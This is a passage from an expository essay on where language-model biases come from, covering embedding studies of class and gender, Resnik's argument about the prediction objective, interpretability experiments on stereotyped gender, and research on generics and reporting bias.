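Saussure's theory fits stereotypes less well than the frequent comparisons suggest. English would distinguish "sheep" from "mutton" even if people rarely used either word. Similarly, "the nurse hung up his coat" and "the nurse hung up her coat" are equally grammatical. How often people write each version is a matter of language use, which Saussure separated from the language system. The stereotype would then lie in the part of language that he thought a linguist could ignore.

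### Measuring class in a century of books

*The Geometry of Culture* (2019), by Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, connects embeddings with cultural theory by examining how Americans understood social class. It applies the vector arithmetic that relates "king" to "queen" to other contrasts. Subtracting the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich" gives a direction from poverty to affluence. A single pair is unreliable because "rich" also describes food and soil, so the researchers collected many pairs of opposites, such as "priceless" and "worthless", from five thesauruses and averaged the differences.

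If vectors had only two numbers, two pairs might give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), because the second numbers, which reflect peculiarities of each pair, cancel out. A word's score is the cosine between its vector and this average. If "golf" were (0.6, 0.8) and "boxing" (−0.28, 0.96), golf would score 0.6 and boxing −0.28, so golf would count as the richer sport. In a real embedding of Google News, golf and tennis fell on the rich side, boxing fell on the poor side, and baseball and basketball were close to neutral.

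To check such scores, Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to rate 59 items from 0 to 100. One question asked how working class or upper class a steak is. Others asked how feminine or masculine, and how white or African American, each item is. The correlations between the average ratings and the embedding scores were:

| Text behind the embedding | Class | Gender | Race |
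|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books, 2000–2012 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Web pages | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. That share is 81% for gender on web pages, 28% for class in the books, and only 7% for race. The researchers argue that these figures are conservative because errors in the survey can only weaken a correlation. But they also chose items they expected to differ strongly, which tends to raise it. Some items were first names, and associating a woman's name with femininity is not really a stereotype. The 2018 preprint by Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, also called *The Geometry of Culture*, breaks down one comparison by subject. When respondents rated two first names as racially different, the Google News embedding ordered them the same way every time. For clothing, where respondents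 saw little racial difference, it did so only 51.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

The racial terms "black" and "white" also name colours, so a direction built from them captures much that is unrelated to people. The skin-tone test that Apsel and Jones ran on chatbots may have had the same flaw.

A second check used ratings from the 1950s, when thirty college students scored common words on twenty scales, such as good to bad. Word scores from an embedding of books from that decade correlated significantly with the students' ratings on all twenty scales, and the correlation exceeded 0.60 on six, including beautiful to ugly. This matters for the historical analysis because readers from 1910 can no longer be surveyed.

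Kozlowski and colleagues trained a separate embedding on American books from each decade of the twentieth century. In these embeddings they built seven dimensions: affluence, employment (owner or worker), status, education, cultivation, morality and gender. The relations between the dimensions changed little over the century. Cultivation, morality and education stayed closely related. Employment was nearly unrelated to cultivation and education, and owners had slightly worse moral associations than workers. The positions of individual words changed much more. They usually correlated above 0.9 between adjacent decades, but only 0.6 to 0.7 between the first and last decades. Among the words closest to the owner end of the employment dimension, "lords" and "bishop" gave way to "speculator" and "mogul".

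Education was the main exception to this stability. Early in the twentieth century, its link with affluence was weak and came entirely through cultivation. Among words equally associated with cultivation, those more strongly associated with education were slightly less associated with affluence. By the 1990s, education was strongly linked to affluence independently of cultivation.

The gender result matters most for the inheritance explanation. The books associated affluence slightly with femininity, although men earned more and owned more. In the first decade, "perfume", "jewels" and "gems" were among the nouns closest to affluence, and all were strongly feminine. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that rich men displayed their wealth through their wives and daughters. Associations in text therefore do not always match economic facts, even though the gender associations of occupations in Caliskan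 and colleagues' embedding closely matched employment figures. A broad association can also be a poor guide to a model's behaviour. If anything, the link between women and wealth in these books would suggest that a model should recommend higher salaries for women, but Born and colleagues found that models recommended lower ones. A single direction from poor to rich does not separate being surrounded by expensive things from earning a high wage.

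By the end of the century, "patient" and "expectancy" were among the words closest to the worker end of the employment dimension. Kozlowski and colleagues decline to explain this result because it may be a statistical fluke, and they admit that such explanations are easy to invent afterwards.

### The limits of word embeddings

Arseniev-Koehler asks whether embeddings share the weaknesses that critics saw in structuralism, the tradition that grew from Saussure. One criticism is that words also refer to things. People can recognise a recession in a chart of share prices as well as in a newspaper article, but an embedding trained on text has no access to the chart. Experience also changes the associations between words. In one embedding trained only on text, the nearest neighbours of "apple" were "apples", "pear", "fruit" and "berry". When researchers added sound recordings to the training,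 the nearest neighbours became "bite", "snack", "chips" and "chew".

This limit affects some words more than others. Hardly anyone has experienced royalty, and no one can point to what "epistemic" means, yet people use both words competently, presumably because they learned them largely from other words. Many stereotypes could spread the same way, since a person may associate a distant nationality with a trait without having met anyone from the country. For these stereotypes, text is a plausible source for people as well as for models.

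Measuring culture along lines between opposites is also a problem because, on a line from "woman" to "man", anything that becomes more feminine must become less masculine, whether or not the culture sees it that way. Gender fits this format unusually well, while measurements of race match human ratings less reliably. Even for gender, the line hides some distinctions. In Finkley and colleagues' experiment, the models mostly wrote about talking animals without using "he" or "she". A score near the middle could describe an animal that people call "he" and "she" equally often, or one that they call neither.

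Static embeddings also make meaning look too uniform, because they give "depression" the same vector whether it refers to an illness or an economy. Transformers largely solve this problem by giving a word a different vector in each context. In a study that Arseniev-Koehler cites, a single fixed vector captured, on average, less than 5% of what a word's context-sensitive vectors contained. But the surrounding words do not always show who is speaking. How people understand "awesome" depends partly on their age, gender and neighbourhood, which a sentence containing the word may not mention.

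Whether such limits are faults depends on how the embedding is used. A sociologist who uses it only to estimate associations needs just the weak form of the distributional hypothesis and can check the results with a survey. Treating the embedding as a model of how people learn culture requires something closer to the strong form, which good correlations with survey ratings do not establish.

### Whose associations are they?

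The associations in an embedding come from the combined writing of many people who disagree. Kozlowski and colleagues describe their source as a "literary public". Poor and marginalised people published few of the books used, and genre and audience influence what an author writes. Harris's method assumed that a community speaks consistently, but the sociolinguist William Labov rejected this assumption after finding that even individual New Yorkers' speech varied too much.

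Kozlowski and colleagues also trained embeddings on American and British books from 1890 to 1910. Some class associations differed between the two countries, so an average would have described neither accurately. "Worker" and "farmer" had lower-class associations in the British books but not in the American ones. The period's usual word for Black people had a much stronger link to the lower class in the American books.

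Psychologists have a similar dispute over whether the implicit association test measures personal attitudes or associations absorbed from the culture. A man who campaigns to bring more men into nursing may still be quicker to pair "nurse" with "she" because he knows the stereotype. Nosek and Hansen defended the attitude reading in *The associations in our heads belong to us* (2008). They found that scores were related to people's own stated attitudes and had little to do with what those people thought others in their culture believed. This is evidence against the simplest version of the cultural reading, but the attitudes could still have come from the culture originally.

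*The Bias of Crowds* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2017) proposes that implicit bias mostly reflects which associations a situation brings to mind. A person's score on a test of implicit bias can change considerably between sittings, while the average for a region remains stable and often correlates with regional inequalities. On this account, averages reflect environments more than the people in them. This fits the view that language models inherit bias from their training text, since a body of text also combines the associations of many people and is part of their environment.

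Connor and Evers replied in 2020 that ordinary measurement error could produce the same pattern. If each person has a stable bias but the test adds a large random error, averaging 10,000 people shrinks that error a hundredfold, so the regional figure will be steady even though the biases belong to individuals. Stable averages therefore fit both accounts. Van Loon and colleagues' study of tweets might have linked regional scores to regional language, but the link vanished once they controlled for how often Black names appeared, so the study doesn't help much to decide between the accounts either.

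The questions about steak and opera in the *The Geometry of Culture* survey mainly tested knowledge of the culture. Someone can rate opera as upper class while believing that everyone should enjoy it. Agreement between the embeddings and the ratings is therefore evidence that the text contains widely known associations, but it doesn't establish how many people consciously endorse them.

For a language model, the difference between attitude and knowledge lies in how it uses an association. A model needs to know that people associate nursing with women to understand a novel or explain discrimination, but it treats someone unfairly only if the association affects a decision, such as whom to recommend for a job.

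### Models as records of a culture

In *Mapping the latent spaces of culture*, the literary scholar Underwood argues that language models are better understood as models of culture than as imitations of individual minds. The essay responds to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that language models have no access to meaning because meaning depends on a speaker's intention to communicate. Underwood replies that historians routinely find meaning in genres, nursery rhymes and folktale motifs, which never had a single author with a clear purpose.

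Underwood gives an example from image generation. Artists using CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, found that adding "Unreal Engine" to a request gave the result a consistent, cartoon-like style. Unreal Engine is software for making games, and many pictures online have its name in their captions. The phrase got its effect from these captions, which nobody wrote for that purpose, rather than from the dictionary meaning of "unreal." A stereotype could enter a model in the same way, for example if writers tend to mention a nurse's sex only when he is a man.

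Underwood also shows why the same bias can be valuable in one setting and harmful in another. A historian comparing abolitionist newspapers with their opponents needs models that reproduce the biases of each. A company that offers one model to everyone has to choose among perspectives or blend them, and either choice will leave some people out.

James Evans, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Culture*, later developed a broader version of this view with Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and Cosma Shalizi. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) compares such models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have accumulated. Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines* (2025) returns to structuralism and argues that language models produce language as a cultural system, without needing a mind behind it. Both accounts make inherited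 bias unsurprising, just as it is unsurprising that a library contains the prejudices of its authors. But unlike a library, a chatbot answers questions in one confident voice, and a company has trained it to be helpful. The comparison therefore explains where a bias could come from better than it explains why a particular chatbot expresses it.

Linguistic anthropologists object that people create meaning together as they talk. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) applies this idea to chatbots by analysing a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had the internal code name Sydney. When Roose asked for the code name, the chatbot softened its refusal with an apology and a reason, as polite English speakers usually do. Later, Roose repeatedly ignored questions from the chatbot without apologising or giving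 a reason.

Jones and colleagues conclude that the model must contain fairly robust representations of the social side of language. If they are right, text preserves more of Firth's context of situation than one might expect, because people write down conversations, apologies and complaints about rudeness. However, a transcript cannot show whether the politeness came from such writing, because the chatbot also had rules of conduct and post-training commonly rewards polite refusals.

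Some parts of culture leave much fainter traces in text. Kozlowski and colleagues note that people rarely write down the skills and habits they learn by doing. Power can also be hard to find. Of the six dimensions the researchers compared with affluence, employment had the weakest link to it through most of the century, even though owning a business is an obvious way to become rich. Books connected wealth with refinement and prestige instead. They relate this to Karl Marx and the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who both argued that the visible signs of wealth conceal the relations that produce it. A model trained on such books could learn who looks rich without learning why they are rich, so its bias would come partly from what people left out.

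### From a cultural record to a cause

Cultural theory improves the first step of the inheritance explanation, the claim that the text contains the pattern. It directs attention to contrasts, habits of mention and omissions spread across millions of ordinary sentences, rather than to openly prejudiced ones. It also explains why filtering out hateful pages might achieve little. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to many others, the link between "nurse" and "she" is supported by "caring", "gentle", "mother" and many other words, so it could survive the removal of every sentence that states it directly.

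Kozlowski and colleagues write that embeddings contain harmful stereotypes "only because they accurately reflect cultural systems" that are full of them. Their surveys support a general resemblance, but "accurately" is too strong, because in Ethayarajh and colleagues' study compression made "nurse" far more female than the word counts implied. "Only" is also too strong. Texts and survey respondents would agree if people learned the associations from reading, if writers put down what people already thought, or if both reflected the same unequal world. None of these explanations establishes how much a training method adds or what a chatbot does with an association after post-training, so those questions need other evidence.

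## Whether the training objective makes these biases unavoidable

Resnik argues that harmful bias follows from what developers train a language model to do, so cleaning the text or correcting the model later cannot fully remove it. If that is right, learning to predict text puts every bias in the text into the model, and this second step of the inheritance explanation needs no separate proof for each one.

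### Resnik's argument

Resnik treats a language as a probability distribution over sequences of words, and a language model as an approximation of that distribution. The goal of training is to make the approximation as close as possible. Nobody knows the true distribution, so developers measure how close the model is on a very large sample of human writing.

Resnik's next premise is that a model that closely matches the text also captures some of what shaped it. What people write depends on things the text does not state, such as grammar, a rough sense of how objects move, and assumptions about men and women. Resnik thinks it would be "shocking" if a model that predicts text so well had not captured important parts of this. Researchers who use language models to study the human mind already assume that the models have done so, and they have little reason to assume that the models captured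 grammar but not assumptions about men and women.

The last premise is that prediction alone cannot sort what the model has captured. Resnik illustrates it with three facts about nurses:

- Nurses work in healthcare.
- Most nurses dress in blue for work.
- Most nurses would put on a dress for a formal event.

Working in healthcare is part of what "nurse" means, while what nurses wear depends on circumstance. Using blue clothing to guess who is a nurse is fine, but guessing that a party guest is a nurse because she is wearing a dress would be inappropriate, even if the odds supported it. In text, all three facts appear the same way, as words that occur near "nurse" more often than chance predicts. Resnik concludes that a model trained to predict text has no basis for telling them apart.

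Resnik's formula for bias is one divided by the divergence between the output probabilities with and without the input. Suppose a model gives "she" a prior probability of 0.9 for nurses in general, and the input is a passage saying that one particular nurse hung up "his" coat. If the probability of "she" drops to 0.02, the divergence is about 2.16 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the bias is 1/2.16, or 0.46. If it drops only to 0.8, the divergence is 0.044 and the bias is about 23.

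By this measure, a model has little bias if context easily overrides its default, yet it would still call nurses "she" whenever a passage gave no clue to their gender. The nurse example is about that default, so the argument doesn't really depend on the formula. Resnik made the same argument without the formula in his first version, from June 2024.

### What the loss favours

A small calculation shows how training produces the default. Suppose that 90% of the pronouns for "nurse" in the training text are "she" and 10% are "he", and that nothing else in the passage indicates the nurse's sex. For each word, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives "she" a probability of q, its average loss is

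L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

| Probability of "she" | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.362 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 |

The slope of this curve, −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.9. Training therefore moves q towards 0.9, up if the model is even-handed and down if it exaggerates the association. The objective explains why a model would inherit a bias from its training text, but not why it would amplify one.

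The way words are chosen when the model writes can still amplify a bias, without any change in what the model has learned. If the software draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, 90% of the nurses will be "she". If it always picks the most likely word, every nurse will be "she", even if the training text had been only 51% female. Many systems use a method in between, with a setting called temperature (T). They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01 before rescaling, so "she" appears 98.8% of the time.

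The calculation also shows that the training objective only weakly favors any single bias. An even split raises the loss by 0.368 nats, but only at pronouns for nurses in passages without other clues. If those pronouns make up one word in a million, the average loss per word rises by less than 0.0000004 nats, which is too little to notice. A model without this bias could predict text practically as well. The difficulty is that there are a great many such associations, and the useful ones are mixed up with the harmful ones.

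### Accurate reports of an unequal society

If 90% of the pronouns for nurses are "she", the best prediction is to give "she" a probability of 0.9, whatever the reason for the imbalance. For example, a town might have 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and a newspaper that interviews each nurse once and always gets the pronoun right. The best prediction would still be 0.9, even if no writer was prejudiced and every report was true.

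The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson makes the same point in *Algorithmic Bias* about a program that learns to predict from people's age whether they are good with computers. The program's training examples could be unrepresentative, perhaps because the programmer collected them at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching residents of an assisted living facility to use social media. Or a prejudiced person could have labelled competent old people as incompetent. But a random sample with correct labels would still link age to computer skill if old people are worse with computers on average, which might itself be a result of discrimination. Careful data collection can correct the sample and the labels, but it doesn't change that average.

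This is the strongest reason to doubt that removing prejudiced writing would remove bias. It fits Caliskan and colleagues' finding that the gender associations of occupations closely match employment figures. It also implies that associations should follow local facts. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) cites OECD figures for 2021 in which women made up over 70% of doctors in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, but 36% in the United States. Truthful Latvian text should therefore link "doctor" with women.

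Accurate statistics cannot explain all of these biases, though. Online media present women as younger than men in the same occupations, but census data do not support this, and no census figure could justify associating a group's first names with unpleasantness. Using accurate statistics can still be unfair. If women earn less than men for the same work, a model that forecasts salaries correctly will predict a lower salary for a woman. When she asks what salary to request, that forecast is bad advice, and following it helps maintain the pay gap.

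### Bias without a biased belief

Johnson's program shows how a model can be biased even if nobody gave it a prejudiced rule and it holds no beliefs. The program stores its examples and finds the five people closest in age to each new person. If most of the five are bad with computers, it labels the new person the same way. Given lengths and widths instead of ages, the same code sorts skis from snowboards. The program acts as if it contained a rule that old people are bad with computers, but its code has no such rule, and Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit".

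She thinks people can be biased in the same way. Three colleagues might each assume that Jan, who is elderly, needs help joining a video call. The first believes that old people are bad with computers and admits it. The second sincerely denies believing this, but judges Jan by her resemblance to people he has met. The third never considers Jan's age, but judges her by her trust in Fox News, whose viewers had a median age of 65. All three treat old people the same way as each other, although only the first believes the stereotype.

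Fox News is a proxy here, a seemingly harmless attribute that correlates with a sensitive one. Proxies are a problem for the remedy Resnik suggests. He would like models to separate a word's stable, conventional meaning from what people happen to convey with it. The conventional meaning of "nurse", for example, doesn't include gender. Developers could then prevent certain inferences from relying on certain properties, such as gender. But a system that may not use gender can still use a career break or a hobby that correlates with it. Blocking proxies tends to make the system's judgements less accurate, because they often carry real information. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

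Johnson (2024) generalizes this in *Varieties of Bias*. Evidence rarely settles a question by itself, and Johnson defines a bias as whatever leads a system to one conclusion when several fit the evidence. For example, human vision interprets shading as if light came from above, which is why a shaded circle on flat paper can look like a bump. On this account, any system that learns from limited evidence must have biases, and many are useful. The philosopher Thomas Kelly instead reserves the word for systematic departures from a genuine norm.

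The prediction of 0.9 is a bias on Johnson's account, because the passage leaves the nurse's sex open and the model fills the gap. Kelly's account treats it as unbiased as a forecast of text, since it is exactly right, but someone who used it to decide whom to interview for a nursing job would break a norm of fair treatment. Resnik's argument is most convincing about bias in Johnson's neutral sense. To show that unfair treatment is unavoidable, Resnik also has to establish that a model cannot keep its forecasts separate from its decisions.

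### Can models tell meaning from circumstance?

Resnik accepts the objection that he has not proved that models lack the distinctions he describes, but he asks critics for a counterargument or evidence. He adds that asking a model to explain those distinctions would not be enough, because a model can give the right answer and still have the underlying bias.

Part of a counterargument already existed. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that under certain assumptions, word prediction is enough to reveal which sentences follow from which. Their simplest case assumes writers who choose at random among the sentences they believe to be true. Then sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

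p(xy) = p(xx)

In words, after writing x, such a writer is as likely to add y as to repeat x. If x is "Ana is a nurse", then "Ana works in healthcare" is true whenever x is true, so it follows x as often as x follows itself. "Ana is a woman" is true in only 90% of those situations, so it follows x about 0.9 times as often. The probabilities in a perfect model of this text would therefore differ between a definition and a strong regularity, but not between blue clothes and dresses if both were equally common among nurses.

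Real writers don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also proved a version of their result for writers who try to be informative and brief, but applying it by counting sentences is impractical. They estimate that comparing four-word sentences would take about 10 billion sentences, and comparing ten-word sentences would take 10 million times as many.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* Using the models' probabilities, the test identified entailment well above chance on standard datasets, and it generally worked better with models that predicted text better. But the models gave higher probabilities to sentences that followed from earlier text. The theory predicts lower ones, because it assumes that writers avoid stating what already follows. The mismatch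 may arise because people often repeat and explain themselves. In samples from six kinds of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them, whereas strictly concise writers would produce fewer than one in 10,000. The proof therefore rests on a false assumption about writers, but its conclusion that prediction can teach a model something about meaning holds up fairly well.

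Evidence from inside models meets Resnik's demand more directly. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared sentences about events that are probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". They took pairs of sentences from two categories, subtracted the model's internal vector for one from its vector for the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction. In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions sorted new sentences as well as the models' own probabilities did, and often much better. The sentences used to find the directions were about equally rare in ordinary text across the four categories, so frequency is unlikely to explain the result.

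A model can therefore distinguish nonsense from what is merely unusual. This is similar to distinguishing a nurse who has nothing to do with healthcare from a nurse who is a man, but not quite the same, because the inconceivable sentences broke rules about which nouns can go with which verbs and did not contradict definitions.

In a study closer to the nurse example, Limisiewicz and colleagues looked in Llama models for factual gender, as in "king", and stereotyped gender, as in the names of professions. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, factual gender was concentrated in a few dimensions of the internal vectors, each strongly related to it, while stereotyped gender was spread thinly over hundreds. The thin spread is roughly what one would expect of a bias that isn't written down anywhere as a rule. They then edited twelve layers to delete the stereotyped part, which removed about 99%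 of the stereotype signal in each layer and kept between 31% and 46% of the factual signal.

The edit also reduced the measured influence of stereotypes on the model's choice between "he" and "she" from 0.244 to 0.119, and that of factual gender from 0.322 to 0.206. The model predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as before, as its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose only from 19.68 to 19.90. A smaller model got noticeably worse, going from 21.28 to 23.66.

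The two kinds of gender are thus partly separable, and training the model to predict text produced the separation. But "king" also goes with "he" far more consistently than most professions do, so the separation may reflect a difference of degree and not of kind. The model's internal structure made the deletion possible, but the researchers had to decide that stereotypes should be deleted and supply the list of stereotyped professions.

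### Can models tell acceptable inferences from unacceptable ones?

Blue clothes and dresses are a harder test because they differ in what people ought to infer from them, but people write about that too. To continue "It is sexist to assume that every woman on the ward is a", a model must have learned both the stereotype and the objection to it. Prediction can therefore teach a model which inferences people condemn, but it also teaches the model to continue a sexist character's speech convincingly. The main problem is that even if a model learns the norm, the training objective does not reward it for following the norm in its own decisions.

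We know more about what models do with such norms after post-training. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently. Under American law, for instance, a synagogue hiring an executive director may limit its search to Reform Jews. The ten models they tested often failed to recognise such cases, and instructions to avoid bias could make this worse. These models seem to have learned a rule of equal treatment and to apply it too widely, which is the opposite of copying every group difference in their training text.

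Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models use equal treatment as a shortcut. They asked models to decide whether group membership should matter before answering. They tested ten models on four sets of questions, and in 28 of the 40 combinations, the models recognized relevant differences best with this method.

They also looked for the two principles inside the models. They gave a model the same scenario with either the correct principle or the wrong one attached, and noted which neurons changed most. Disabling the neurons tied to "difference" reduced correct answers by 17.11% on average in cases that called for different treatment, and disabling those tied to equal treatment reduced them by 34.89% in cases that called for equality. Disabling the same number of random neurons did much less damage.

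This is evidence that post-trained models represent something like the distinction that Resnik thinks they lack. However, the researchers found the neurons by stating the principle in the prompt, so the neurons may be involved in following that instruction rather than in judging the case. The models had also been post-trained, so it is unclear how much of the distinction came from prediction alone.

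### Base models and deployed systems

The case that these biases are unavoidable is strongest for base models. If a model matched its training text perfectly, its predictions in any given context would reproduce every association that the text contained in that context. This is true almost by definition, and some of Resnik's early readers complained that he was stating the obvious. They pointed out that nobody writes or judges from a neutral standpoint, so post-training can only replace one set of biases with another. Resnik is sympathetic to this view.

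Another objection is that the argument depends on current methods. Resnik agrees that it assumes a single general-purpose model, a huge and largely unselected body of text, and no evidence from outside text, and that his conclusion could change if these assumptions no longer held. But changing the methods might help less than hoped. The imaginary town's accurate newspaper would pass any quality filter, and photographs of the town's hospital would show nine women for every man.

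Prediction alone does not determine a deployed system's output. The operator can change how the software picks words, or remove names from a request for salary advice, although other details may convey the same information. Post-training also changes the objective. Resnik emphasises the penalty that keeps a model close to its pretrained state, but a large enough difference in reward can overcome it. In the standard form of this training, the optimal new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If the pretrained model favours "she" over "he" by nine to one, making them equally likely requires a reward for "he" that exceeds the reward for "she" by β ln 9, or about 2.2β.

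In practice, correcting these biases through human ratings is difficult because people usually rate one answer, or a few, at a time. They have no reason to object to a single story about a female nurse, because the bias appears only across many stories. Resnik compares such corrections to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else. His main example is prejudice against speakers of African American English, which persisted in models that had learned to speak well of African Americans.

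*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) covers four models that had been trained on example answers. It counts a model as biased if it keeps giving the same answer to a question of opinion that has many valid ones. When asked directly, the models were biased on between 35.8% and 77.7% of 4,442 sets of questions. Only about a quarter of these biases persisted when the question came in a different form. Those that did were harder to remove and much more likely to match the answer the pretrained model favoured. The questions covered opinions of all kinds, not just views about social groups, but the results suggest that pretraining leaves a minority of biases that are hard to remove, while many others depend on how someone asks the question.

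## Categories, generalisations and hedges in language, and what models do with them

"Some boys like trucks" and "Boys like trucks" produce almost the same word counts, but they make different claims. The first is about an unknown number of boys, while the second is about boys in general. A language model learns from such choices of wording as well as from which words occur together.

### Nouns and kinds

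Describing a habit with a noun can make it seem part of who a person is. In *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers* (1999), Gelman and Heyman told 115 children aged five or seven about people such as Rose, who eats a lot of carrots. Half of the children heard that Rose "is a carrot-eater", and the other half heard that she eats carrots whenever she can. The children who heard the noun thought the habit was more likely to last and to continue if circumstances changed.

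Generics have a similar effect for whole groups. A generic attributes something to a kind without specifying how many members it applies to, and exceptions don't disprove it. Clelland and Haigh (2025) explain in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* that one caesarean section disproves the claim that all women give birth vaginally, but not the claim that women give birth vaginally.

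In *Cultural transmission of social essentialism* (2012), Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek tested how generics affect listeners. They showed four-year-olds and adults pictures of an imaginary group, the Zarpies, whose members differed in age, sex and race so that nobody could match them to a familiar group. Some participants heard generics, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others heard the same facts about individual Zarpies. The generics led both children and adults to treat Zarpies as sharing a fixed, inborn nature, a belief psychologists call essentialism. The researchers then led a group of parents to hold this belief about Zarpies, and those parents used more generics when they talked about them with their children.

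Cultures and periods differ widely in which social groups they treat this way. Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes (2015), in *What a Loaded Generalization*, conclude that people learn essentialist beliefs about race, religion and nationality from one another, and that generics are an important means of passing them on.

A later experiment suggests that generics convey that a trait is no accident, but not necessarily that it is inborn. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, used generics to describe the biological or cultural traits of an invented group to 240 American children aged four to nine. The children always concluded that the traits were no accident. But the youngest attributed them to upbringing, while the older ones attributed them to upbringing or an inborn nature, depending on the kind of trait. This weaker effect is enough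 to explain how models could inherit biases from text. Text full of generics about a group can teach a reader, or a model, that a trait belongs to the group for some reason, even if no writer thought it inborn.

### The missing proportion

People accept both "insects have six legs" and "mosquitoes carry malaria". The two sentences have the same form, but almost all insects have six legs, while fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry malaria. People also accept "lions have manes" and reject "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes.

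Ryu, Yang and Park proposed an explanation in 2022, which Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, later tested on language models. Ryu and colleagues asked people to rate generics and fitted this formula to 64 sentences that attribute a property to a kind:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is how acceptable people find the sentence, from −3 to 3. P is how likely they think a member of the kind is to have the property, from 0 to 100. C is how likely something with the property is to belong to the kind, from −3 to 3. For lions, C is very high for having a mane and very low for being male. The last term means that P matters less when C is high.

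The formula also shows why a reader cannot infer a proportion from a generic. Suppose a sentence about some group gets an acceptance rating of about 1.7. If the trait is highly distinctive (C = 3), the formula gives that rating when P is only 5, because −1.81 + 0.2 + 3.48 − 0.15 = 1.72. If the trait is moderately distinctive (C = 0), P has to be about 88. Reading the sentence a thousand times doesn't help a model, because repetition makes the sentence more probable without indicating the proportion. The model has to get that from other text.

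People need little evidence to accept a generic, but according to earlier research described by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) in *Generics in science communication*, undergraduates take generics to cover almost all members of a kind. A writer can therefore base a generic on a few cases, and readers may apply it to nearly everyone in the group. Peters and Ojea Quintana (2024) note in *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?* that people also often misremember statements with a quantifier, such as "some" or "many", as generics.

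### What writers leave out

A learner could instead estimate proportions by counting individual cases, such as how many of the surgeons in a text are women. Reporting bias, the habit of writing down the unusual and omitting the obvious, makes this unreliable. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme found "murdered" far more often than "exhaled" in a large body of text.

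For social groups, the bias often takes the form of an added word. Linguists call a plain form unmarked and a form with something added marked. Where people expect a surgeon to be a man, "surgeon" is unmarked and "female surgeon" is marked. People expect a nurse to be a woman, hence the many uses of "male nurse" that Bolukbasi and colleagues noted.

An invented example shows how marking can mislead a learner in two opposite directions. Suppose that a body of text mentions 1,000 surgeons, 700 of them men, and that writers add "male" for 1% of the men. The result depends on how often they add "female" for the women:

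| Women whom writers call "female surgeon" | Women among surgeons with "male" or "female" added | Men among those called just "surgeon" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 72% |
| 50% | 96% | 82% |
| 90% | 97% | 96% |

Counting only the explicit phrases would suggest that most surgeons are women. A model that learned which pronouns follow plain "surgeon" would favour male pronouns, and in the last row it would use them far more than the true 70% of the time. That model would seem to exaggerate the share of men when compared with a list of hospital staff, even though it had reproduced its text exactly. A comparison with employment figures therefore cannot show that a model amplifies the bias in its training text.

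Models inherit this bias in an unusual way. The male default comes from all the sentences that mention a surgeon without adding a gender, but even writers who added "female" to draw attention to women in surgery helped to create it.

### How models treat generics and exceptions

People often treat generic statements as universal ones. In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) recount experiments in which people accepted "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time. Even those who had just judged that male ducks do not lay eggs accepted it on almost 20% of trials.

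To see whether language models do the same, Allaway and colleagues generated about 370,000 examples and exceptions for 17,000 generics. For "birds can fly", a sparrow is an example and a penguin is an exception. The models also tended to treat generics as universal claims, and mentioning exceptions did not entirely stop this. They inferred that Polly can fly from the statement that Polly is a bird, but they were less consistent about revising such conclusions when given new information.

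The models could have copied this error from human writing. They could also have arrived at it independently, because a model trained on sentences like "ducks lay eggs", and on few about male ducks, has little evidence that males are an exception.

Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, measured how models quantify generics without asking them anything. They put "all", "most" or "some" before a generic and calculated how surprising the model found the words for the property:

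H = −(1/n) Σ log p(word i | all earlier words)

Here n is the number of words in the property, and the quantifier with the lowest H fits best. If a model gives "stripes" a probability of 0.5 after "all tigers have" and 0.2 after "some tigers have", H is 0.69 for "all" and 1.61 for "some", so "all" fits better. For generics that people had written on web pages and Reddit, "all" and "most" each fitted best about 40% of the time, and "some" about 18%. If this measure is right, nearly one in five of these generics makes only a weak claim.

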